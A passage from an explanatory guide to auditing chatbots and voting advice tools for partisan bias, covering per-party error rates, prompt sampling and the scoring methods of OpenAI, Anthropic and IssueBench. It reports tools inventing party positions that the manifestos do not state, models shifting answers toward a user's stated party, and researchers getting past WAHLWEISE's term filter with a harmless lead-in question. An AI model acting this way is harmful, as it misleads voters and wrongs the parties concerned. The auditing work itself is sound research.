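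Only 21 of Wahl.Chat's replies (5.5%) were the opposite of the party's answer. In nearly four fifths of the deviations, either the tool or the party was neutral. Some of these may not be mistakes. In heise online's *Electorally*, a WAHLWEISE developer points out that the answers parties give to Wahl-O-Mat don't necessarily appear in their manifestos. A tool that correctly finds no position in a manifesto may therefore be counted as wrong.

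Other deviations were clear errors. The SPD's manifesto commits the party to military support for Ukraine, but WAHLWEISE reported no clear position for one version of the question and disagreement for the other. The FDP had told Wahl-O-Mat that new heating systems running entirely on fossil fuels should remain legal, but Wahl.Chat inferred that the party might oppose this because it favours climate-friendly technology and carbon trading. The material Wahl.Chat cited didn't settle the question.

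An auditor can separate the two cases by checking each deviation against the manifesto. If the manifesto states the position, the tool made a mistake. If it doesn't, the auditor should record whether the tool reported that the manifesto states no position or invented one.

Shortly before the election, Michel Schimpf, one of Wahl.Chat's founders, told Euronews (2025) that the tool did make errors, but that this would be much less of a problem than with other sources because users can click through to the manifestos. He later told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that if the bot can't find an answer, it tells the user that the party didn't address the point. The heating reply shows that it didn't always do so.

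Wahl.Chat's answers could also change within days. The Greens had told Wahl-O-Mat they wanted to abolish the EU's increased tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Wahl.Chat first replied that the party was probably against abolishing them, and two days later that it had found no explicit position. TU Dortmund University's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025) counts both replies as wrong, although the second may describe the manifesto correctly. When the team repeated some questions between 18 and 21 February, it could not reproduce all its results, particularly for Wahl.Chat.

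The form of the question mattered more with WAHLWEISE. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, the tool's answer changed from agreement or a neutral position to disagreement when the question offered two answers instead of three. No combination changed in the opposite direction.

This tendency can disadvantage some parties even if the model treats every party name alike. Suppose one party agrees with 25 of the 38 statements and another with 13, and both disagree with the rest. A tool that always reports disagreement is wrong about the first party 66% of the time and about the second 34% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare each party's error rate with the rate that would result from always giving the same answer.

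WAHLWEISE also had a filter that blocked questions containing sensitive terms. The Dortmund team got around it by first asking a harmless question about education and digitalisation. The tool then named the FDP as the party most likely to share the values of a banned far-right group. Its stated reason was that both were liberal and cosmopolitan. The question encouraged a false answer by assuming that some party must share the group's values, but the error still harmed one particular party, and a test limited to VAA statements would have missed it.

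### Answers from memory

General chatbots often answer without access to a party's manifesto. *GermanPartiesQA* tested six commercial models in January 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, by asking how each party had responded to 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements. It counted only exact matches as correct. GPT-4o was the most accurate and Cohere's Command the least. Accuracy was particularly low for the SPD and the CDU/CSU, the two large parties of the centre.

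This may be because a model can guess many of the answers of a consistently left-wing or right-wing party, while centre parties are harder to predict. The statements also came from ten state elections and only one federal election. A state branch can disagree with the national party, which probably appears more often in the training data.

As in the Hungarian test, chatbots seem to be less accurate about new parties. Validaitor, a company that tests AI systems, found accuracy of 60% to 80% for general models, with GPT-4o (version of 20 November 2024) scoring highest. For the newly founded BSW, accuracy was below 50%.

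*GermanPartiesQA* also examined whether models adjust their own political answers to the user. The researchers began some prompts with "I am", followed by the name, party and other details of a leading politician. When the politician was from the CDU/CSU, GPT-4o's agreement with that party rose by more than 24%, Command R+'s by more than 12% and Claude 3 Sonnet's by just over 2%. Prompts that began with "You are" and told the model to play the politician had almost the same effect. The researchers therefore call this "persona-based steerability" rather than "sycophancy", which implies that a model is trying to please the user.

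That experiment measured the models' opinions, so it doesn't show whether they also misreport party positions to please the user. An auditor could test this by asking where the Greens stand on a tariff, once posing as a Green voter and once as an AfD voter. Unlike an opinion question, this one has a correct answer, and it is the same for both voters, so if the replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

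### What happens when the evidence is poor

If a finished tool reports a wrong position, its reply doesn't show whether the search or the model caused the error. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) removed the search and gave the models the evidence directly. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash between 20 May and 5 June 2026 on seven German and eight Dutch parties, using statements from the 2025 editions of Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer.

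The evidence was each party's explanation of its answer. Another model rewrote each explanation as a passage of four to six sentences that opened with the party's position. The researchers then varied the evidence in five ways.

| Evidence | What the model received | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The rewritten passage | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of clear |
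| False | An opposing party's position under this party's name | within 1 point of clear |
| Missing | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A version that hid the party's position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The clear passage and one with the opposite position | 80% |

Three smaller language models judged each reply by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it captured the position, added unsupported claims or sounded too certain. The majority decided, and no human checked the verdicts. The scores therefore do not measure how many positions the models got right. The 97% is an average over such checks, so it is not comparable with the 75% of Wahl.Chat's replies that matched the party's answer. The task was also easier, because the first sentence of the clear passage gave the position.

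A model scored well on false evidence if it faithfully repeated the false passage. That is the right behaviour for a tool that has to stick to its sources, but the voter would still get the wrong position. A high score therefore does not protect voters when a search fetches the wrong party's text.

When the evidence was clear, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The largest gaps between parties appeared when evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer when it had no passage. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from memory. Of the answers from memory, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

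Qwen's score for Die Linke was 28 points below that of the other parties when evidence was missing. This doesn't mean that it got Die Linke wrong more often. The judges checked only whether the reply took a definite position, admitted that evidence was missing and used outside knowledge. A reply that admits the gap but then states a position from memory fails two of these three checks, even if the position is correct. Peters and colleagues report a difference of 42 points between Die Linke and the other parties in how often Qwen drew on outside knowledge. If each of those extra replies failed two checks, the score would fall by

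42 × 2/3 = 28 points

which matches the gap. Qwen was readier to answer about Die Linke without evidence, and whether that hurts the party depends on how many of those answers were wrong.

When the evidence was vague, the models often reported a position that the passage did not contain, and they pointed out the limits of the evidence in only 61% of cases. With contradictory evidence about German parties, GPT-5.4 and Qwen frequently reported only the first passage, while Claude mentioned both without fully describing either. Peters and colleagues suspect that the models favored the first passage because it tended to match what they had already learned about the party. Swapping the two passages would test this, because a model that relies on what it has learned should then favor the second. In the Dutch test, the models did not favor the first passage.

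### Replacing party names with labels

Peters and colleagues also ran the kind of label test proposed above for the Dutch and German advice, replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" and leaving everything else unchanged. An auditor can calculate the effect for each party:

name effect = score with the real name − score with the label

Suppose one party scores 70% under its real name and 82% when a label replaces the name, while another scores 90% and 91%. The name effects are −12 and −1 points. The names therefore account for 11 points of the 20-point gap between the parties under their real names, and the other nine points must have another cause, such as the difficulty of the passages.

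This method works only if the auditor supplies the evidence, since a model can't recall the position of "Party A". It may also underestimate the effect, because a model could recognise a party from its arguments. For example, a passage that calls for leaving the euro considerably narrows down which party it could be.

In Germany, hiding the names made the biggest difference to how strongly the models worded the parties' views. All three models toned down some parties' language more than others', and GPT-5.4 did this the most. The AfD was the strongest outlier. When labels replaced the names, GPT-5.4 softened the language less. The AfD's results improved most and the SPD's changed least. Since the passages were identical, the models were reacting partly to the name. Hiding the names did not have this effect in the Dutch test.

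The amount of softening is less certain than the effect of the name. The rewriting had roughly doubled the use of intensifying words such as "massive" and "absolutely" in the German passages, so a model that toned them down may sometimes have come closer to the party's original wording. The three judges also disagreed more about softening than about any other aspect of impartiality, and all three agreed in only 76% of cases.

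Milder language could help the AfD by making it more acceptable to undecided voters, or harm it by hiding what appeals to its supporters. The test did not measure readers' reactions, so it can show unequal treatment but not who gains from it.

### Error rates with a margin for each party

A chatbot that misreports some parties' positions more often than others' can tilt its advice even if the errors don't push parties left or right. Suppose a voter shares all of one party's positions, but the chatbot misreports 12 of the 38. Under StemWijzer's rule, the match falls from 100% to 68%. If the chatbot misreports eight of another party's positions, a voter who shares all of that party's positions gets a 79% match. Errors can also make a party look closer to people who disagree with it.

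The numbers in this example are close to Wahl.Chat's error rates of 32% for the Greens and 21% for the AfD. Before calling this a tilt, an auditor has to estimate how much the rates could vary with the choice of statements. For an error rate p based on n statements, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The Dortmund team asked 76 questions about each party, two for each of 38 statements. It is safer to set n at 38, because rewording a question adds little information about other political issues. The interval is then 17% to 46% for the Greens and 8% to 34% for the AfD.

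Two parties' error rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. Since the tool answered the same statements for both parties, the auditor can compare them using the statements where it was wrong about only one. Suppose it was wrong about only the Greens on nine statements, about only the AfD on five, and about both on three. A sign test on the split of nine to five gives a p-value of about 0.42, so chance could easily explain the difference.

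If the two error rates stayed the same, it would take about 130 statements for the gap between them to exceed its margin of error. A single edition of Wahl-O-Mat has far fewer, so an auditor would have to combine several VAAs for the same election.

Qwen's result for Die Linke is much less likely to be due to chance. With 38 statements, the margin of error for a yes-or-no measure is at most 16 points, well below the 42-point difference in how often Qwen drew on outside knowledge. The BSW's results are less certain because Wahl-O-Mat contained explanations from the party for only 17 statements. At a pass rate of 80%, the margin is 19 points with 17 statements and 13 points with 38.

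An audit should publish these figures for every party, including the number of statements, and report opposite answers separately from neutral ones and refusals. A single accuracy score for Wahl.Chat would hide that the Greens had the highest overall error rate, while the tool most often reported the opposite position for the CDU and the FDP, at 7.9% each.

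## What voters ask chatbots and how to sample it

The Dortmund team could test Wahl.Chat on every statement in Wahl-O-Mat because there were only 38. Nobody has a complete list of what voters ask ChatGPT or Gemini, so an auditor has to sample questions. The choice of questions can favour a party, just as the choice of statements can in a VAA. The evidence so far suggests that most people ask short factual questions and rarely state their own views.

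### How many voters ask

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of chatbot users, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs before the election, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. But only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. These figures don't show how many people asked a chatbot which party to vote for.

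Before the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc, a research consortium of five universities, asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), 10% said they were likely to and another 13% said they might. The share who said they were likely to was 17.2% among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% among those aged 55 and over. These are intentions, so actual use could have been higher or lower.

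The figures for 2026 mostly concern news in general. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people worldwide used chatbots as a news source, up three percentage points from the year before. In Germany, the figure was 5%. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by Medienanstalt NRW, the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, cites both numbers. In the United States, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported before the November midterms that some voters were using chatbots to research their ballots and to choose a candidate.

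Young people use chatbots more than older people do, so a tilt against a party with many young supporters would reach a larger share of its potential voters than the same tilt against a party supported mainly by pensioners. An auditor estimating the effect on an election therefore needs to know which voters put questions to chatbots, as well as what they ask.

### How 2,009 Germans worded their prompts

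Most audits use prompts that researchers invented. Medienanstalt NRW instead had 2,009 people in Germany write their own, between 24 March and 1 April 2026. All were at least 16 and used chatbots at least occasionally. The survey page contained a working chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini (version of April 2025), and each person completed two tasks:

- In the open task, they used the chatbot to find out about any political topic that currently interested them.
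- In the set task, they chose up to three topics from a list. They then saw a headline about the one they knew least about and used the chatbot to learn more.

The researchers sorted the prompts into twelve types by length and by form, such as question, statement or request. The table combines some of the types and covers only the first prompt in each conversation.

| First prompt | Open task | Set task |
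|---|---|---|
| One complete question | 59% | 69% |
| Keywords, as in a search engine | 27% | 9% |
| Several sentences | 6% | 9% |
| One complete request | 4% | 4% |
| Other short or one-sentence prompts | 4% | 8% |

Typical examples were "Iran Krieg" (Iran war) and a question about who won a state election. Fewer than 1% of first prompts gave the chatbot a role, such as journalist or expert. The study's guide for auditors sensibly recommends using common prompt types more often than rare ones. However, it gives incomplete questions and one-sentence statements as examples of common types, and neither made up more than about 3% of first prompts in either task. Auditors should instead weight prompt types by their frequency in the study's results.

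Medienanstalt NRW did not count how many prompts revealed the user's own views. The nearest figure is the share of first prompts that consisted only of statements, which was 2.2% in the open task and 5.3% in the set task. Some of these statements were opinions, such as that requiring real names online is bad, while others repeated the news. Questions can also reveal a view. For example, one participant asked who was to blame for the Iran war, assuming that somebody was. Participants explicitly agreed with the chatbot's previous answer in fewer than 7% of later prompts, and disagreed in fewer than 7%.

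Few of these prompts resemble the complete voter profiles in the Dutch and German tests. The profiles can still be useful, because a rare request for voting advice may affect a vote more than many questions about the news. But neither task asked participants to seek voting advice, so the study can't show how people word such a request or how many opinions they include.

### Using logs of real conversations

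Conversation logs avoid the artificial setting of a survey. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Language models classified the users' messages, and 3.9% of the conversations contained at least one political message. Users wanted information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, asked for help with writing in 13.0%, and expressed an opinion or argued a point in 9.4%.

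Elections were a small part of this. In WildChat, the largest collection, 3.3% of conversations were political, and 4.8% of those were about elections and voting. That leaves

3,176,122 × 3.3% × 4.8% ≈ 5,000 conversations

from the whole world over more than two years. Policy and government services were each almost four times as common as elections. An auditor preparing for one national election would find few relevant examples, and none about a party founded since the logs ended.

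The logs also come from unusual groups of users. WildChat offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to release their conversations. Another collection comes from a site for comparing models, and the third, ShareChat, contains conversations that users chose to share through a public link. Users took an explicit political position in 27.8% of ShareChat's political conversations but only 8.2% of WildChat's. An audit that used ShareChat alone would heavily overrepresent opinionated prompts. It could also miss a party's supporters if they rarely publish their chats, even if many of them ask chatbots about politics.

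Political prompts also change with events. Zu found that political conversations in the United States became more opinionated and more emotional after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. In the German open task, many participants asked about the war in Iran, which had begun a few weeks earlier. Prompts from that week would make foreign policy look more important to voters than prompts from a month when rents were the main issue.

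### When people ask about one party's issue

The mix of issues can change an audit's result even if the chatbot treats every question the same way. Suppose an anti-immigration party comes first in 60% of a chatbot's answers about immigration and in 10% of its answers about everything else. If immigration makes up 10% of the questions, the party's overall share is

10% × 60% + 90% × 10% = 15%

If immigration makes up 40% of the questions, the party's share is 30%. A party can therefore double its share because more people ask about an issue it "owns".

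That increase could occur without any tilt, since people who ask about immigration may be closer to this party. The auditor has to compare the answers with a baseline for the same questions. If the baseline gives the party 50% on immigration and 10% on other issues, the chatbot favours it by ten points on immigration and not at all elsewhere. The overall tilt is then one point with the first mix of questions and four with the second. An audit should report the tilt for each issue separately, so that others can recalculate the overall tilt when voters' interests change.

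### Combining templates with issues

Logs rarely contain the same request about many different issues, which makes it hard to tell whether the issue or the wording caused a difference in the answers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, solved this by taking real prompts apart and recombining them:

1. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five sets of conversations and kept 408,100, after removing other languages than English and clearly irrelevant requests, such as those about programming.
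2. GPT-4 identified 32,100 of these as political. Software sorted 19,600 of them into groups of at least 15 similar prompts, from which the researchers drew 212 issues.
3. Annotators took the political prompts that asked for help with writing and replaced the issue with a blank, keeping any spelling mistakes. This produced 3,916 different templates, such as a request to write a blog post about the missing issue.
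4. The researchers worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way (for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad") and put every version into every template.

The result is 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. Every issue appears in the same templates, so differences between issues can't come from the templates.

Writing requests made up only 13.0% of the political messages in the logs that Zu studied, and IssueBench leaves out the much more common requests for information. Röttger and colleagues suggest applying their method to information requests as well. They also discarded groups of prompts that asked for forecasts, including one about the next British election. Forecasts could matter for small parties, because a chatbot's answer that a party has no chance may discourage people from voting for it.

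Grouping the prompts creates another gap. About 12,500 political prompts didn't fit into any group, and an issue that few English-speaking users raised could not make the list. For example, rules on farm emissions are central to the Dutch farmers' party BBB but could easily be too rare in such data to be included. An audit based on the list would then miss any error on the issue that matters most to the party's voters.

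Giving all 212 issues equal weight would also distort a partisan comparison, because 25 of them concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which the main parties hardly differ. Röttger and colleagues compared models with US voters on the 20 issues for which they had matching voter data. In November 2024, the models they tested, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20. The researchers acknowledge that these issues may not represent US politics as a whole. A different set of issues could change the size of the gap.

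### Asking the same questions every day

Researchers can write their own questions to cover subjects missing from older logs, and repeat them to see how answers change during a campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. One version was the plain question, and the others added an instruction, such as to explain the reasoning, or a detail about the user, such as "I am a Democrat". They put most of the prompts to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024.

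The answers sometimes changed abruptly and stayed different. A change in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October coincided with a new version of the model. Answers from several Claude and GPT models changed on 3 September, with no announced update to explain it. The changes were often mild, but an audit from August may not describe the model that people used in October. Repeating a fixed list of questions makes such changes visible.

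Its weakness is that the researchers decide what counts as an election question. Of the 573 questions, 387 were requests for election predictions, exit poll results or the models' descriptions of their own behaviour. Cen and colleagues included many of these to study the models and don't claim that voters ask them. An average over the full list would therefore be a poor measure of what voters see.

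The 17 election issues came from surveys of what mattered most to voters. A list drawn from surveys gives less weight to passing news than a chat log does, but people may not ask chatbots about the issues they consider most important. Someone who cares most about abortion may already know where the candidates stand and ask about tariffs instead. If the issues that top the polls are one party's strongest, the list will contain more questions on them than voters actually ask.

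The questions covered Joe Biden, Donald Trump and, from 23 July, Kamala Harris, who joined the race after the researchers had designed the survey. The study asked nothing about minor candidates, so it could not detect whether models misrepresented them. A list for a European election would need questions about every party on the ballot and open questions that name no party, since only open questions can show which parties the chatbot leaves out.

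### Why two voters' conversations diverge

All three methods can produce thousands of first questions, but many people also ask follow-up questions. In the German set task, 1,370 of the 2,009 participants wrote at least one. With the study's twelve prompt types, a four-prompt conversation can take 12⁴ = 20,736 forms, not counting the choice of issue.

Politics may also come up late in a conversation. In WildChat, Zu found political content in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Longer conversations have more chances to touch on politics, so this doesn't mean that length itself leads people to politics. But a sample of opening prompts, like the one behind IssueBench, would miss someone who starts by asking about a rent increase and ends up asking which party would cap rents.

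Each answer also affects the next question. If a chatbot names three parties, the user will probably ask about one of those three. Suppose it leaves one party out of 20% of its answers to single questions. If the answers in a four-answer conversation were independent, that party would be missing from 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of conversations. If a party missing from the first answer never came up later, it would be missing from 20% of them. Testing only single questions can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

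Whether a chatbot searches the web also depends on the prompt. In the German study, 67% of first prompts in the open task triggered a search, compared with 47% of follow-ups. The figure was 95% for first prompts in that task that contained a word such as "current" or "today". Such prompts often concern recent events, but the word made a search more likely even after the researchers accounted for that. One person may therefore get an answer about a party from this week's news, while another gets an answer about the same party from older training data. The lack of a search probably hurts new parties most, since chatbots seem to have less information about them. Even when both users trigger a search, the results can change from one day to the next.

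Many chatbots also store users' preferences and draw on earlier conversations. A user who has complained about asylum policy for months may get a different answer to a neutral question about the parties than a new user does. Cen and colleagues avoided this by testing models through the developers' interfaces instead of the consumer chatbots. At the time, they would have needed new consumer accounts every day to remove the effect of past chats, and prompt limits would have made a survey of this size difficult. Their "I am a Democrat" prompts test the effect of one stated fact about the user, so the results are weak evidence of how months of stored conversations affect answers.

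Medienanstalt NRW recommends measuring the effect of memory by treating previous use as a test variable. An auditor could prepare several accounts with left-wing histories, several with right-wing histories and several with none, then ask them all the same question on the same day. Each group needs more than one account because a chatbot can give different answers even to users with identical histories. The auditor could then repeat the test with search switched off, and then with a fixed series of follow-up questions, changing one condition at a time.

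## Scoring free text for partisan tilt

A voting advice application (VAA) uses a formula to turn a voter's answers into a score. A chatbot answers open questions in prose, which an auditor has to turn into a number before comparing parties. OpenAI and Anthropic use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's text. Other researchers ask people how slanted an answer seems to them, or record whether a text supports or opposes a policy. These methods use different definitions of neutrality, so the same text can get different scores.

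### OpenAI's five signs of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has one neutral question, plus a mild and an emotionally charged question from each of two perspectives, liberal and conservative. Among the questions about the Mexican border, the charged liberal one includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

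GPT-5 thinking acts as the judge and checks each answer for five problems:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue that has several legitimate ones
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The judge then gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The baseline is OpenAI's own standard of objectivity, which the company illustrated with a reference answer to each question. The scoring is strict enough that even the reference answers didn't score zero. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

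The score measures how much bias an answer contains but not which side it helps. An answer that inflames a liberal user and one that inflames a conservative user both raise it. OpenAI compared the groups of questions and found that its models were least objective on charged liberal ones. The cause could be the models or the questions, since it is hard to write two equally charged questions. Even the mild questions don't match exactly. The liberal one about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, and the conservative one asks about the costs of an open border.

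OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones, which is still low but a hundred times higher.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take. One request might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic combined 150 topics with nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence, which gave 1,350 pairs.

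Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as the judge, comparing the two answers in each pair. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, it assesses arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, creative writing on originality, and explanations on clarity and accuracy. It can find the first answer better, the second answer better, or both similarly helpful. The baseline is equal help for both sides, so a pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

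Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. The Claude models ran with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the instructions their companies normally add.

These percentages don't show direction either. With a score of 95%, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven. The better answer could have gone to the left in 34 of them and to the right in the other 34, or to the same side in all 68. The judge records which answer was better, so an auditor can calculate the direction:

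net tilt = (pairs in which the left got the better answer − pairs in which the right did) ÷ all pairs

The result would be zero if the 68 pairs split evenly and five percentage points if all of them favoured the left. If the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 43 to 25 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But nine pairs share each topic, so the split would have to be wider.

Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Scores this close to the maximum barely distinguish models, but the models may still differ on a second measure, the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views. In the 2025 test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did so substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

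### Slant as readers perceive it

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked members of the public to judge chatbot answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them.

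Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Harrison (2025), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that people found nearly all the models' answers left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

An answer counts as neutral here if readers don't see it as favouring either party. Democrats as well as Republicans saw a slant to the left, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflected Republicans' own politics. People can also mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, but the researchers doubt that this explains their result, because most of the topics involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle.

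Even so, the result depends on who is reading. Americans may see support for public health insurance as left-wing, while many conservatives in other countries accept it. The same chatbot answer could therefore seem slanted in one country and neutral in another.

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, especially Republicans. A test of a model without its usual instructions may therefore overstate the slant that users of the finished chatbot see.

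### Counting texts for and against

IssueBench, the collection of writing requests built from real prompts, measures the position a text takes. Röttger and colleagues sorted each reply into one of five classes (only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against) or marked it as a refusal. They tested eight models in November 2024 and added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025.

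When a prompt named an issue without taking a side, at least half of GPT-4o mini's replies fell into the same class on 180 of the 212 issues. That class was neutral on 69 issues and either for or against on the other 111. The ten models had very similar patterns. The clearest exceptions concerned China, whose political system Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 most often described positively.

To relate these stances to parties, the researchers calculated a net stance for each issue:

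net stance = share of replies in favour − share of replies against

They calculated the same figure for Democratic and Republican voters from their answers on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political issues. Over 20 issues, the models' average distance was 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters, out of a maximum of 2.

An auditor could instead define neutrality as an equal number of texts for and against, or a net stance of zero. This is different from neutrality between the parties. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly divided, with a net stance of −0.04, so a model that wrote equally often for and against it would have matched them almost exactly. The models' actual net stances ranged from −0.51 to −0.47. An equal balance also makes no sense for some issues in IssueBench, such as domestic violence.

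Röttger and colleagues also told the models which side to take. When told to write positively, GPT-4o mini usually complied on 167 issues, and on 77 of those it usually added a point for the other side. When told to write negatively, it usually complied on 197 issues, and on 86 of those it usually added an opposing point. The researchers count this as a mild distortion because the user hadn't asked for it, while Anthropic treats the same behaviour as a sign that a model considers counterarguments. A student may welcome the extra point and a campaigner writing a leaflet may not, but for partisan tilt it matters most whether both sides get such additions equally often.

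### One pair of answers, three results

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for the case for capping rents, and another asks for the case against. The reply in favour is 200 words long and cites three studies on evictions and household budgets. The reply against is 60 words long and gives no figures, only a moving story about a retired couple who can no longer afford repairs to the flat they let. Neither reply mentions the other side.

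| Method | Case for the cap | Case against the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of mirrored requests | more evidence and depth | less evidence and depth | uneven, to the left's advantage |
| Readers' ratings, from −2 (left) to +2 (right) | −0.4 | +1.0 | average +0.3, slightly right |
| Stance coding | only in favour | only against | balanced |

Readers in this example find the emotional story more slanted than the list of studies, even though the story helps its side less. Stance coding doesn't measure the quality of either text. All three results correctly describe the same replies, so the claim that "the chatbot leans left" is incomplete unless it names the method used.

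Real answers show how much the scoring rule can matter. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 essay, repeats a newspaper's test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The test counted how often an answer gave only left-leaning arguments. Among other instructions, it limited answers to 30 words and asked for ninth-grade language. The essay removes these conditions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
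|---|---|---|
| All the original instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| None of the instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Each fringe question had a supposedly right-wing answer that few Republicans support, such as using the military to conquer territory for resources. Removing these questions is reasonable, but it lets the auditor influence the result in the same way that a VAA's editors can when they choose statements.

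The author then had model judges score the answers again under a stricter rule, which counted an answer as tilted if it preferred one side, even if it mentioned both. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's preferred the left at least slightly. Depending on the rule, an auditor could therefore report a left-wing tilt in 16% or 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions. Claude was the more balanced model under both rules, so the comparison between the models is more robust than either percentage.

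### Refusals, length and choice of facts

A chatbot can disadvantage a party by refusing to help its supporters. If it refuses 10% of right-wing requests and no left-wing ones, its overall refusal rate is 5%, the same as if it refused 5% on each side. Anthropic reports a combined rate for each model, such as 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4, which doesn't show whether one side got more refusals. The comparison of answers should catch a one-sided refusal, because the user on the other side got more help, but could miss a model that refuses both requests, because two refusals are similarly unhelpful.

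A chatbot can refuse one side more often than the other, even if each refusal seems neutral to readers because it contains so little text. IssueBench, which classifies refusals separately, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused most requests to write positively on 24 issues and most requests to write negatively on 4. The difference isn't necessarily political, because some of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. But a net stance based only on texts for and against leaves out refusals, so an auditor should publish the refusal rate for each side next to it.

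Length affects the score in two ways. If one side gets three paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, Anthropic's judge should mark the pair as uneven. A word limit on both sides can also affect the result, as the GPT-5.5 test showed, because a model with only 30 words often leaves out one side. The word "essay" in the original instructions may have had a similar effect by suggesting a one-sided text, although the tests of individual instructions were too small to confirm this. An audit should use the lengths people get in practice, or report short and long answers separately.

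None of these methods scores the order in which an answer mentions the parties. Anthropic chose not to require words such as "although" to appear at the same point in both answers, since wording varies naturally even in balanced texts. That makes sense for essays, but if a user asks which parties want to cap rents, the party listed first may benefit, as it does in a VAA. An auditor can record each party's place in the list and compare the parties' average places over many answers.

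The choice of facts is the hardest to score, because a judge has to know what is missing. A text might give the strongest argument for a cap and a weak one against it. It would be coded as ambivalent in stance coding, and OpenAI's judge might accept it because it covers both sides. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. The most direct test would be to ask supporters of each side whether the answer contains their best arguments, because a model judge can only guess.

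Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If most of the evidence on a tariff supports one side, a balanced answer may mislead the reader, and an accurate one may seem to favour a party. In its instructions, Anthropic asks for equal evidence in arguments and accuracy in explanations, but the two sides may not have equally good evidence. An auditor can reduce this problem by scoring factual questions against reliable sources and using mirrored requests for questions about values.

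### How reliable the judges are

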